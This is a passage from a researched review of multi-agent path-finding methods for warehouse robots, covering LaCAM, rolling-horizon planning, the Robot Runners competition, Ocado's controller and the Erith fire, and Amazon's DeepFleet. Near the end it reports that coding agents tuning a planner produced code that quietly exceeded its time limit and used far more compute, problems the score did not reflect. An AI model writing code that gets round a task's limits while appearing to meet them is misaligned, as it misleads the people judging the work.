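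The proof does not depend on PIBT. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (Okumura, 2026), a later paper on robots that push boxes, notes that the search would be exhaustive even if random walks supplied the successors. LaCAM's speed, however, does depend on PIBT. When Okumura replaced PIBT in 2022 with a greedy rule that lacked priority inheritance, LaCAM failed in most settings on the test map.

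### How LaCAM* approaches the optimum

LaCAM stops at the first plan it finds. The 2023 version, LaCAM*, keeps improving the plan until time runs out. For each configuration, it stores the lowest known cost from the start, the predecessor on the path with that cost, and all the neighbouring configurations found so far. When the search reaches a known configuration by a new route, it records the link and recalculates the costs. If the new route has a lower cost, it also updates the configuration's predecessor.

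The stored predecessors thus always give the lowest-cost path through the links found so far. When the search ends, it has covered every link that could lower that cost, so the path is optimal. To finish sooner, LaCAM* skips any configuration whose cost so far, plus a lower bound on the remaining cost, is at least the cost of the best complete plan found so far.

The proof requires a cost that adds up step by step. The makespan does, but the sum of costs does not, because a robot's rest at its goal counts only if the robot later has to move away. LaCAM* therefore minimizes a close substitute, the number of steps robots spend not resting at their goals.

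On six small puzzles, LaCAM* found optimal or nearly optimal plans within a second. Proving a plan optimal took longer, and on two of the puzzles the search did not finish within the 30-second limit. With larger fleets, the plans improve slowly. Okumura compared LaCAM* with AFS, an anytime planner based on Conflict-Based Search, on a 32 × 32 map. The last two columns give the number of steps above the total of the robots' shortest distances, first for the initial plan and then after 30 seconds:

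| Agents | Solved by AFS | Solved by LaCAM* | Excess, AFS | Excess, LaCAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 25, then 24 | 159, then 118 |
| 100 | 56% | 100% | 140, then 139 | 609, then 545 |
| 150 | 0% | 100% | none solved | 1,463, then 1,368 |

With 100 agents, LaCAM* found its first plan in 2 milliseconds, while AFS took about 7 seconds. An operator who can wait that long and has a small enough fleet gets a much better plan from AFS. LaCAM*'s eventual optimality matters little in practice if its plan improves this little in the time available.

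### Benchmark results

The original LaCAM solved every instance with 400 agents on a 32 × 32 map with 20% obstacles, in a median time of one second. The other fast planners mostly failed to solve these instances within 30 seconds. On a warehouse map with two-lane corridors, LaCAM was the only planner tested that solved all instances with up to 10,000 agents, and it took at most 30 seconds on each.

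LaCAM* solved 99% of 13,900 instances on 33 standard maps, with up to 1,000 agents, within ten seconds each. All its failures were on one maze with passages a single cell wide. When agents filled 90% of the free cells, it solved every instance with 9,772 agents in a maze with wider passages, in a median time of 56 seconds, and 68% of instances with 2,943 agents on a 64 × 64 map with random obstacles.

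Okumura followed this with a re-engineered version, lacam3, in 2024. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) rank it among the leading search-based planners and obtain better plans in dense settings by guiding LaCAM with a trained network. Success rates on the older standard maps no longer distinguish the best planners. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies*, Veerapaneni (2026) compared learned and conventional planners on 27 of these maps but left out LaCAM* because earlier work had shown that it solved every instance on them within a minute.

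### One lane or two

The original LaCAM solved all instances in the two-lane warehouse but often failed in a version of the same map with one-lane corridors. To find the reason, Okumura built a small test in which pairs of robots had to trade places in narrow passages. The search took 128 iterations for one pair, 23,907 for two and 287,440 for three. It treats two configurations as different even if only one robot has moved, so it tries many positions for one pair before it makes progress with another. Separate pairs also slow Conflict-Based Search for a similar reason.

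The 2023 paper repaired much of this by adding a swap rule to PIBT. The rule checks whether two adjacent robots in a narrow passage have to change order, and whether there is a junction nearby where they can. If so, one robot reverses its preferences and drives away from its goal, pulling the other along behind it. The table shows median results in the one-lane warehouse, for instances that both versions solved:

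| Agents | Iterations, plain PIBT | Iterations, with swap rule | Time, plain PIBT | Time, with swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 374 | 366 | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |
| 300 | 54,802 | 392 | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 500 | 181,459 | 410 | 18.1 s | 0.5 s |

The weakness reappeared in 2026 with more realistic robots. Nagai and Okumura adapted four fast planners to robots that turn, accelerate and brake, and that cannot enter a cell another robot has just left. They gave each planner ten seconds per instance. LaCAM had the highest success rate on most of the 12 maps, often with several hundred robots. It solved every instance in the two-lane warehouse but again failed often in the one-lane version, where it did substantially worse than MAPF-LNS2 and prioritized planning, which plans the robots one after another in a fixed order.

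Nagai and Okumura's explanation that PIBT's greedy moves jam in single lanes is plausible, because the two maps differ mainly in corridor width. Their published algorithm has no swap step, so it is unclear whether the 2023 repair would also work for such robots. One-lane aisles open at both ends can satisfy the condition of PIBT's theorem, but a one-shot plan must end with every robot parked, and a robot parked in a one-lane aisle blocks it.

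Robots that cannot stop immediately also make the search harder. In the standard model, the fleet can undo any move. A robot at speed cannot, so the search can reach configurations with no safe continuation. This probably explains another result in the same paper. On a test map with 50 to 200 robots, LaCAM solved none of the instances when it committed to all six steps of PIBT's plan at a time, but solved all of them when it committed only to the first step and then planned again.

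### Short horizons with a completeness proof

LaCAM normally finds a complete plan before the robots move, and some fleets cannot wait that long. The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon, requires planning for 10,000 agents within a second, according to Jiang and colleagues. Many planners therefore resolve collisions only for the next few steps, let the robots move, and plan again. Veerapaneni writes that nearly all of these planners can end in deadlock or livelock. His thesis presents two ways to prevent this, both of which rely on a record of where the fleet has been.

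Real-Time LaCAM keeps its search tree between steps. It searches until the time for the current step runs out, then the robots move to the next configuration on the path found so far. The planner makes this configuration the new root by reversing the link the robots just followed, and resumes the search. If the search returns to a configuration from an earlier round, the planner adds constraints there, as LaCAM does. In the dead-end corridor, this would force the robots out of their loop, whereas a planner that restarted at every step could repeat the loop forever. In Veerapaneni's tests, Real-Time LaCAM matched ordinary LaCAM's success rate and total planning time. Restarting at every step gave lower success rates, especially when the time per step was short. Reversing a link is possible only if the robots can undo the move, so the method does not directly apply to robots that need room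 to brake.

The other approach, WinC-MAPF, stores penalties. When the fleet passes through a configuration without getting closer to a solution, the planner raises its estimate of how far that configuration is from a solution. If the fleet keeps looping through the same configurations, their estimates rise until the planner chooses another way out. The penalties apply to groups of interacting robots, not to the whole fleet. Otherwise, if a robot moved at the far end of the warehouse, the planner would treat an old jam as a new configuration.

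With these penalties, even a version of Conflict-Based Search that plans a single step at a time is complete. It solved some congested instances that ordinary Conflict-Based Search and EECBS could not, even though both planned all the way to the goals. The proof requires the planner to find the best available step each time, but a later chapter of the thesis extends the framework to planners that accept slightly worse steps.

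### What completeness leaves open

A complete planner may still take too long. A large fleet has too many configurations for LaCAM to search them all and report that an instance has no solution, so the separate solvability tests remain useful. Solvable instances can also require a lot of search, even with a small fleet, as Okumura's corridor test with six robots shows.

Completeness does not guarantee a good plan either. On one of the small puzzles from 2022, LaCAM's median plan had a sum of costs of 1,752, while the optimum was 121. Plan quality also depends heavily on the distances that PIBT uses to rank cells. Veerapaneni replaced the exact distances on a 32 × 32 map with grid distances that ignore obstacles. With 400 robots, LaCAM still solved 95% of the instances, but its average path was 907 steps long, compared with 49 with exact distances. He also tested exact distances with small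 random errors that made them too low. LaCAM's plans were still reasonable with errors of up to 6%, but far worse with errors of up to 7%. With errors of up to 10%, PIBT solved nothing, and LaCAM's plans were about 100 times worse than with exact distances.

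## Planning for a warehouse with a continuous stream of orders

LaCAM can stop searching once it has a plan that parks every robot on its goal. In lifelong MAPF, where success means high throughput, there is no final plan because later goals are not known in advance. The planner also has to plan at least as fast as the robots carry out its plans. If it takes ten seconds to plan five seconds of driving, the fleet stands still at least half the time.

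*Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) identifies a serious limit in each of three earlier approaches. Treating the whole stream of orders as one problem requires knowing every goal in advance, and the attempt cited in the paper handled only 20 robots. Replanning paths for the whole fleet at every step is slow. Replanning only for robots that have just received a new goal is fast, but it is guaranteed to find paths only on maps where a robot can travel between any two stopping places without passing through a third. Storage warehouses can meet this condition, but sorting centres typically don't.

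### Replanning every few steps

Li and colleagues' alternative is Rolling-Horizon Collision Resolution, or RHCR. The operator chooses a window of w steps, within which paths must not collide, and a replanning period of h steps, which may not exceed w. With w = 10 and h = 5, each round works as follows:

1. Note where each robot is and estimate the least time it needs for its remaining goals. If that is under five steps, request more goals, so that the robot does not run out of work before the next round.
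2. Plan a path for each robot through all its goals in order. Resolve every collision in the first ten steps. Beyond that, ignore the other robots and let each one follow its shortest path.
3. Let the robots drive the first five steps.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and start again.

Most MAPF planners can do step 2 with small changes. For example, Conflict-Based Search only has to ignore collisions after step ten, which keeps its tree small. Because h is at most w, the planner checks every step before the robots drive it, and the robots can always wait safely on the grid. The short window therefore does not weaken the safety property.

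A shorter planning window can even improve the plan. In one example with three robots, planning eight steps ahead leads to two waits, while planning four steps ahead leads to only one. With the longer window, a robot waits early to avoid a distant collision that a later change of goals would have prevented anyway.

### Deadlock at the edge of the window

A window that is too short can stop the robots permanently. In Li and colleagues' example, twelve cells lettered A to L form a loop. Robot 1 is in B and has to reach E, three cells away. Robot 2 is next to it in C and has to reach L, three cells away in the opposite direction. One of them has to take the long way round, which is nine steps, so the shortest collision-free plan takes 12 steps in total.

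The planner also sees a cheaper plan that is not real. Both robots wait until the window ends and then drive through each other, at a time when the planner no longer checks for collisions. This costs w + 3 steps per robot:

| Window | Wait, then drive through each other | One robot goes round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |

With w = 2 and h = 2, a central planner has the robots wait. Two steps later the configuration is the same, so the planner produces the same plan, and the robots wait forever. This deadlock occurs even though the planner plans for both robots and solves every window optimally.

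The remedy is a progress test. After each round of planning, RHCR counts the robots that would be closer to finishing their goals at the end of the window than at the start. If there are fewer than a chosen number p, it widens the window and plans again. In the loop with p = 1, the count is zero for a window of two. With a window of three, the planner finds the detour, robot 1 reaches E, and the plan passes. (If the tie at 12 had gone the other way, the test would have widened the window to four.)

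Li and colleagues used p = 1 in most of their experiments. This setting detects a standstill of the whole fleet, but two robots can stay stuck face to face as long as a third keeps moving. A larger p makes the test stricter but takes more computation. With 60 robots, p = 60 and a starting window of five steps, the average window grew to about ten steps. The fleet completed 2.10 tasks per step, compared with 1.72 for a fixed window of five and 2.02 for a fixed window of ten. Planning took 0.35 seconds per round, compared with 0.07 for the fixed window of five and 0.17 for the fixed window of ten.

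The progress test does not rule out starvation either. At a busy junction, throughput can be highest when one robot waits forever to cross a stream of others, even with an unlimited window. Li and colleagues chose throughput over a guarantee that every robot eventually gets through.

### How many robots the window allows

The largest experiments used a simulated sorting centre of 37 × 77 cells, in which robots carry packages from 50 stations to 275 chutes. One-way lanes removed head-on conflicts. The planner inside RHCR was Priority-Based Search, which resolves each collision by deciding which of the two robots has priority. It replanned every five steps and had at most a minute for each round:

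| Robots | Window | Tasks per step | Planning time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5 | 20.7 | 3.0 s |
| 700 | 10 | 21.2 | 4.8 s |
| 700 | unlimited | 21.3 | 16.2 s |
| 1,000 | 5 | 28.0 | 11.0 s |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28.8 | 21.3 s |
| 1,000 | unlimited | none | over a minute |

With 700 robots, the shortest window reduced throughput by about 3% and cut planning time by a factor of five. The choice of planner mattered even more, since RHCR handled 600 robots with the bounded-suboptimal ECBS but only 100 with Conflict-Based Search.

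A thousand robots filled 38.9% of the free cells, but planning took 11 seconds for every five steps. That is too slow for robots that cross a cell in about a second, because they would finish five steps in about five seconds.

### When robots run late

RHCR, like the planners before it, assumes that every robot completes every move on time. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption by keeping the order of moves in a plan and discarding its clock times. Its action dependency graph has one node for each action in the plan and two kinds of arrow. One kind links each robot's actions in sequence, and the other links actions of different robots. If the plan has robot B leave a cell before robot A enters it, an arrow runs from B's departure to A's entry.

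In the nine-cell crossing from the section on Conflict-Based Search, B drives from N through C to S while A waits at W for one step and then follows through C to E. The graph for this plan has one arrow between the robots, from "B moves from C to S" to "A moves from W to C". The control program sends A its move only after B has reported reaching S. If B stalls in C for a minute, A waits at W for a minute and arrives late, but the robots don't collide, whatever their speed or acceleration.

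Whether such a fleet can deadlock depends on the graph. If the arrows never form a circle, some unfinished action always has all its predecessors finished, so at least one robot can proceed. A plan has finitely many actions, so the fleet eventually completes it. This argument has several conditions:

- The plan contains no circular dependency. Four robots in a 2 × 2 block that all move one cell clockwise create one, because each has to wait until the robot ahead has left. Such a move is valid in MAPF but needs perfect synchronization. The planner therefore has to avoid it, although PIBT's theorem relies on exactly this kind of rotation when a loop is full.
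- Every action eventually finishes, and the robot reports it. If a robot breaks down or a report gets lost, the robots scheduled behind it stop safely but stay stopped until someone intervenes.
- For continuous operation, parked robots never block the others. Hönig and colleagues assume a map with the same kind of stopping places as the older lifelong planners required.

The graph also lets the planner work while the robots drive. Hönig and colleagues' program picks a point some actions ahead for each robot and follows the arrows backwards to find everything that has to happen first. The robots finish these actions while the planner computes a new plan that starts from where they will end up. If a robot meets an unexpected obstacle, it stops, clears its remaining commands and triggers a new plan.

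The method was tested in an Amazon Robotics simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 packing stations. Replanning took 15 seconds on average, but no robot ran out of commands or collided. Over 500 seconds, the stations were busy 24% of the time, compared with 9% under a simpler controller that made the whole fleet wait for the slowest robot at every step. A second test with 12 robots, six of them physical, also had no collisions, even when the experimenters changed one robot's top speed and added a virtual obstacle.

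When one robot is very late, a fixed order makes every robot scheduled behind it wait, including robots that could safely have gone first. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) addresses this problem with a graph in which some arrows can be reversed. An optimization program repeatedly chooses the order with the lowest total completion time, and its constraints exclude orders that would cause a deadlock.

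Li, Zanardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FICO* that dependency graphs work by adjusting a finished plan. A fleet with a continuous stream of orders doesn't have one, so the program has to rebuild the graph every round. FICO instead plans a few steps ahead from the robots' actual positions and splits the fleet into groups that cannot interact within that time. It starts moving fleets of thousands of robots within 15 milliseconds. Under random disturbances, its throughput was up to 35.7% higher than that of PIBT, which also reacts to actual positions at every step.

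### The League of Robot Runners

The League of Robot Runners tests lifelong planners under a much tighter time limit than the RHCR experiments. In the 2023 competition, each entry had one second per step to plan for up to 10,000 robots. Each quarter turn also took a robot one step. If a planner took longer than a second, the robots stood still until it finished. One map had 800 robots on 819 free cells.

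Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, describe the winning entry. According to them, RHCR with its usual planners can handle at most hundreds of robots within a second. They kept its window but replaced the planner. PIBT first produces a complete plan for the window, which takes no more than a quarter of a second for 10,000 robots. In the remaining time, several processor cores pick small groups of robots, replan their paths and keep any improvement. The entry scored 9.755 out of 10, ahead of 9.502 for the runner-up. The score for each of the ten instances is the entry's throughput divided by the best that any team achieved:

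| Map | Free cells | Robots | Window | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 819 | 400 | 15 | 0.992 |
| Random obstacles | 819 | 800 | 1 | 0.806 |
| City | 47,240 | 3,000 | 20 | 1.000 |
| Warehouse | 38,586 | 8,000 | 10 | 0.996 |
| Sorting centre | 54,320 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.997 |

On four of the instances, including the warehouse and the sorting centre, improving the plan for each window initially lowered throughput below that of PIBT alone. This is probably because the planner counts only shortest paths beyond the window, which also caused the deadlock in the loop. A plan that sends hundreds of robots towards the same aisle can therefore score well, because the score leaves out the congestion they will cause when they arrive.

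Jiang and colleagues countered this with guidance graphs, which penalise some directions of travel so that traffic spreads out and forms streams. On three of the crowded instances they also disabled some of the robots. In the densest one, they dropped the longer window and used PIBT one step at a time, and got their only weak score. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* describes a later planner that lets PIBT choose among short sequences of moves instead of single moves. Combined with neighbourhood search and guidance graphs, it outperformed both League winners up to 2025.

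Chen Zhe (2026) reports in *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!* that the 2024/5 season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams. Teams could also assign the tasks for the first time that season. The 2026 season added random delays and a separate track for programs that only manage the execution of a given plan, as a dependency graph does. It ended in July, and results were due on 7 August, but in October the solvers and test data from after 2024 were still not public.

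The newest published results therefore use the 2024 entries as their benchmark. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) used an AI coding agent to write a planner for the small map with random obstacles, starting from published planners, and reran the top two entries of 2024 on the same computer. With 800 robots over 2,000 steps, the new planner completed 4,253 tasks, compared with 3,151 for No Man's Sky and 2,065 for Kitty Knight. With 100 to 700 robots, it beat the better of the two by 7% to 11%. One simple improvement was to let waiting robots turn towards their next move. The search took 42 hours and about $700 of model usage. The planner's settings are specific to this map, but after retuning it did almost as well on a new one.

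### Short-range guidance and learned priorities

LaCAM also works in lifelong settings, but its moves come from PIBT, which sends each robot towards its goal without accounting for congestion ahead. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) adds a short suggested path for each robot that avoids predicted collisions over the next few steps. PIBT tries the suggested move first, then ranks the alternatives by distance to the goal. The planner searches a limited number of steps ahead, executes only the first step and plans again, using the rest of the previous plan as its initial suggestions.

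In 500-step runs with 800 robots, the method had higher throughput than RHCR and took about 90% less time on an open map, a map with random obstacles and a warehouse map. On a video-game map with bottlenecks, its throughput was 81% higher and its time 96% lower. The planners normally used inside RHCR branch at every collision, so they slow down sharply or fail when collisions are frequent.

Machine learning can also improve a central planner by choosing the order in which it plans the robots' paths. Prioritized planning, which plans the robots one after another, is fast, but a poor order can cause long detours or leave a robot with no path. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the order. The network takes in the robots' paths over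 time and proposes several orders. A conventional planner then uses these orders to compute the paths and repairs any remaining conflicts.

In simulations of warehouses like those of Amazon and the automation company Symbotic, throughput was on average 25% higher than when robots were planned in a random order. The network had learned to put robots in congested areas first, and some of them moved away from the jam and opened a path for others. This let the fleet recover quickly even from severe deadlocks. A bad planning order can waste time, but the planner still checks for collisions. In SILLM, another learned system, the network instead proposes the moves themselves.

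### Coding agents that adapt a planner to one warehouse

Operators usually run the same general planner at many sites because experts don't have time to tune it for each one. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model coding agents do this tuning for a simulated floor based on an existing warehouse. It had 100 robots and 691 free cells, with 470 of those cells in corridors one robot wide. The agents started from a lifelong version of LaCAM that also assigns tasks. In each of six campaigns, an agent could change any part of the planning logic and submit 100 versions for scoring on runs it could not see.

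All six campaigns raised throughput. The four with Claude models gained between 43% and 60%, and the two with GPT models gained 22%. The best planner went from 1.23 to 1.97 tasks per step. All six kept their gains on 20 fresh runs, so the improvement was not just the result of picking the luckiest score.

In three of the Claude campaigns, the agents independently found a weakness that LaCAM had also shown in one-lane warehouses. A robot entering a corridor could push a robot that was trying to leave back towards the far end. The agents gave robots leaving a corridor higher priority, so that the entering robot backs off instead. They also added a penalty for assigning tasks behind an occupied corridor cell. Together, these rules account for 28% to 67% of the gains in those campaigns. Both rules resemble published methods.

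Tang and colleagues also tried each of the six planners on seven variations of the site, and the changes raised throughput in 40 of 42 cases. The gains were smaller with 60 robots, when corridors block less often. When 80% of tasks were outbound instead of half, the Claude planners gained only 3% to 10%, and the GPT planners did 6% worse than the original.

None of these changes could cause a collision in an executed plan, because a separate checker, which the agents left unchanged, validates every joint move. Liveness had no comparable protection. The agents optimized only throughput, and Tang and colleagues did not measure how long individual tasks waited, so starvation could have gone unnoticed. A review of the code revealed other problems that were not reflected in the score. One planner spent up to 0.88 seconds on trial runs and then started its main search with a fresh one-second limit,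 so the code did not enforce the limit for the whole call. Some planners also used over 100 times as much computing time as the original.

In their second experiment, a simulation of warehouses run by the automation company KNAPP, Eder and colleagues made liveness a requirement from the start. Their coding agents had to build a planner that provably completes every order unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. In the resulting planner, a fast layer proposes moves much as PIBT does, and a safety layer accepts a move only if it causes no collision and there is still a plan afterwards that brings every robot back to a network of reserved positions. Because this network has more positions than robots, any robot can reach any position in it by shifting the others, as in a sliding puzzle. If the oldest order remains open too long, the planner pauses normal traffic, brings the robots back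 to the network and serves that order first. A robot waiting at a busy crossing would therefore eventually get its turn, which RHCR does not guarantee.

The first version applied this rule so strictly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. The agents then found ways to approve simultaneous moves without losing the return plan. With 65 robots, the final version completed 775 orders per hour, 59% more than KNAPP's own planner, which the company had tuned for that site. The gains on four of the five other sites were much larger, but KNAPP had not tuned its planner for them. The program has many interdependent rules, and Eder and colleagues describe it as hard for developers to audit. The proof covers the algorithm under stated assumptions, so an operator would still have to check that the code implements it correctly.

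## Ocado and Amazon: central control in working warehouses

Ocado and Amazon use central control in working warehouses, where robots can break a wheel or lose their network connection, unlike robots in simulations. Ocado is a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. Most published figures about Ocado's and Amazon's systems come from the companies themselves, in patents, newsroom posts and results statements.

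### How Ocado directs its robots

In Ocado's newer warehouses, groceries sit in bins stacked up to 21 deep. Robots drive on a grid of rails across the top of the stacks and lift the bins out. Ocado Group (2026) reports a worldwide fleet of more than 17,000 robots. *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, reports that the warehouse at Erith in London has two grids, each the size of three football pitches and with over 1,700 robots. Robots there pass one another at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres between them.

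One control system decides all their moves. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told Ingenia that robots dodging one another on their own could not reach the throughput the company needs, though he gave no measured comparison. The most detailed account of the controller is an Ocado patent. Stadie, Whelan and Brett (2021), in *Methods, systems and apparatus for controlling movement of transporting devices*, divide its work into three steps:

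1. Find a route. The program searches for a path for a robot around the routes that other robots have already reserved. If a path conflicts with a reservation, the robot can speed up to get through first or wait somewhere along the way. Otherwise, the program drops that path.
2. Reserve it. The program books each cell on the route for a span of time. No two bookings may overlap, and each includes a margin for lost messages, clocks that disagree and robots slightly off plan.
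3. Clear part of it. The robot receives permission to drive only the next stretch, for example the next three seconds. Before giving permission, the program checks the robots' current positions, speeds and braking ability.

The system Ocado runs may differ from the design in the patent. The European Patent Office's *T 2467/22 (Transporting devices/OCADO)* (2025), an appeal decision on a related application, summarises the same three modules, but it relies on Ocado's own description. Ingenia's account of Erith matches the third step. Each robot there gets clearance to a particular location and reports when it has left a square, so that another can enter.

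The patent's sample algorithm picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of expected travel time and expected "heat", a measure of congestion along the way. Suppose time has a weight of 1, and one route takes 20 seconds with a heat of 30 while another takes 24 seconds with a heat of 10. If heat has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 23 and 25, so the algorithm picks the first route. If heat has a weight of 0.5, the totals are 35 and 29, so it picks the second. The patent suggests that machine learning could set these weights. A badly learned weight would send robots on slow routes, but it could not produce overlapping reservations.

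A robot can always wait at its starting point, so the search never runs out of options. But other robots could keep booking the cells it needs, so this rule alone does not prevent starvation.

### When a robot loses contact

The controller contacts each robot ten times a second. An Ocado engineer told Manufacturing AUTOMATION that one base station does this for 1,000 robots within a radius of 150 metres. A robot driving at 4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres between contacts.

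Under the patented design, each status report from a robot lets the controller extend that robot's clearance. A clearance of three seconds spans about 30 contacts, so the robot can keep driving even if a few messages get lost. If no extension arrives, the robot brakes by itself and stops before its clearance ends, on cells that no other robot has permission to enter. The controller then cancels the robot's remaining reservations and plans a new route. Each command also carries a start time, and a robot that receives the command after that time ignores it and reports the delay, because another robot may by then have permission to enter the same cells.

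Like the dependency graphs used in other warehouse planners, this design grants permission to move based on what the robots have actually done. But here the permission expires, so a robot that loses contact stops and blocks its cell until it regains contact or someone removes it.

For larger faults, the patent describes how the controller can broadcast a stop message to a group of robots. The controller might do this if a robot fails or strays too far from its plan, and it cannot replan fast enough. Because the message goes only to one group, the rest of a large grid can keep working.

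Ocado has since moved the controller from servers at each site to the cloud. Donkin (2023), in *Orchestrating thousands of bots from the cloud*, dates the decision to 2020 and reports no significant outages since the move. Ocado Group's *Annual Financial Report* (2022) lists IT outages among the company's main business risks and notes that sites increasingly depend on one another. If the robots work as the patent describes, an outage should stop them, and therefore deliveries, without causing collisions.

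### The Erith fire

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith and a fire broke out. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records the emergency call at 12:42. About 800 staff left the building before the first crews arrived, and no injuries were reported. The brigade's first statement, reprinted in From the Murky Depths' *Fire crews called to Ocado’s Erith warehouse* (2021), mentions ten fire engines and a fire on the second floor. The response grew to 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, who had the deep-seated fire under control at 02:17 the next day, more than 13 hours after the call.

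According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Two days later, vans were again delivering from the site, and within about a week it was fulfilling orders itself. Even so, in a trading statement that September, Ocado Group estimated that its retail business had lost about 300,000 orders and £35 million of revenue. RTÉ reported forecasts of about £10 million in operating losses and another £10 million in write-offs and other costs. According to InternetRetailing's *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue*, the company did not expect to reach full capacity until the end of November, more than four months after the collision.

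Ocado named the collision as the cause of the fire. Digital Trends noted soon afterwards that the company had not explained how the robots came to collide or how it would prevent a repeat. The public record leaves at least three possibilities open:

- The plan failed. A software error could have given two robots overlapping reservations, or the controller's map of the grid could have been wrong.
- Execution failed. The controller could have cleared a robot to move on the basis of an outdated position, for example if another robot had wrongly reported that it had left a cell.
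- The hardware failed. A robot with a faulty brake could have overrun its clearance, or a loose part could have stuck out into the next lane, where there is less than 10 millimetres to spare.

Ocado probably had the data to tell these apart. According to Ingenia, each robot generates about a gigabyte of data a day, and engineers can replay past operations on a simulated copy of the Erith grid. The same article presents the clearance system as a way to ensure that robots do not collide even if one breaks down. Three robots collided ten months after the article appeared in print, so either the system has a gap or one of its assumptions about the robots did not hold.

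The documented changes concern fire, and most of them came before the collision. In February 2019, a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse at Andover. According to Robotics 24/7, the reported cause was an electrical fault in a battery charger, together with a plastic lid on a robot, so that fire did not start with a coordination failure. Ocado then reviewed its fire safety, and it credits the resulting measures with containing the fire at Erith. This is plausible, although two fires with different origins are a weak test. Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2022) reports that the company is still evaluating further measures against fire. None of this shows whether Ocado changed how its robots avoid one another.

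Ocado Group says its fleet travels 153 million kilometres a year. That distance would be a good basis for a collision rate, but the company does not give the number of collisions.

### Amazon's fleet

In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked in more than 300 facilities, an average of roughly 3,300 per facility. Each floor is a separate coordination problem, so the company does not have to plan paths for a million robots at once.

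*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, is the fullest technical account of the company's system. It describes each warehouse floor as a directed graph on which robots carry out tasks issued by a central coordinator. Robots drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait, and they do not move in synchronized steps. On storage floors they carry whole shelves to workstations, and the stored shelves restrict where they can drive. On sorting floors they carry single packages to drop-off points, and a sudden rush for one destination can cause a jam. The paper lists deadlocks among the problems that delay robots if nobody anticipates them, so central coordination has not eliminated them.

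The paper does not explain how the live system plans routes. In its simulations, robots reserve the places they need to drive through and wait if one is already taken. When two robots claim the same place, one of the simulations uses a tie-break that the paper compares to arbitration by the live controller. This suggests that real robots also depend on a program to settle such claims.

### Four ways to predict a fleet

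DeepFleet is a set of foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data for later adaptation to particular jobs. Amazon trained them on recorded movements from its warehouses, with the task of predicting what the robots would do next. The paper compares four designs:

- The robot-centric model looks at one robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and predicts that robot's next action.
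- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but combines the robot's recent history with a snapshot of the entire floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture, much as a video model predicts the next frame.
- The graph-floor model passes information between neighbouring places on the floor graph and predicts the actions and states of all robots together.

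Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training. Each model predicted 60 seconds ahead by repeatedly using its own predictions as input. The position error is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after correcting for differences in timing. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, this share is 20%, and a prediction of 22% would have an error of 10%.

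| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

If robots actually lost 20% of their time to congestion, the image-floor model would predict a loss of about 57%. In its predictions, robots also jumped large distances from one second to the next. The robot-centric model was the most accurate on most measures, but the robot-floor model had less than half as much error as the robot-centric model on the timing of loading and unloading.

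The models also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of their design. Still, the two models that build on local interactions had the lowest position errors, with far fewer parameters than the other two. Most of what a robot does in the next minute therefore seems to depend on its immediate surroundings, even when a central system assigns the work. This is encouraging for decentralized control, but only indirectly, because predicting how robots move in a well-run fleet is easier than controlling them.

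None of these models could replace the program that prevents collisions. An error of 8.7 metres is several robot lengths, and the correction for timing hides the timing errors that cause robots to collide. In the paper's simulations, the reservation rule acts as a collision shield, a program that checks a model's proposed moves and changes any that would cause a collision.

### What the 10% rests on

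When Amazon announced DeepFleet, it put the improvement in its robots' travel time at 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, called the figure an estimate. The announcement doesn't identify the sites, the previous system or the measurement method, and it describes the gain sometimes as expected and sometimes as already achieved.

*DeepFleet*, which appeared the following month, does not measure travel time. It describes applications that Amazon is still developing, such as congestion forecasting and adaptive routing. If a model trained to reproduce what robots did under the existing controller were used to drive them, their travel times would stay roughly the same. Any gain would have to come from a further step, such as sending robots around a jam that the model predicts.

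If the whole gain came from less congestion, robots must now be losing at least 10% of their travel time to congestion. Amazon could easily check this, because the paper defines the share of time lost to congestion and compares it with the models' predictions, but the paper reports only the prediction errors. The 10% figure is therefore a company estimate without public evidence.

### Floors that make planning easier

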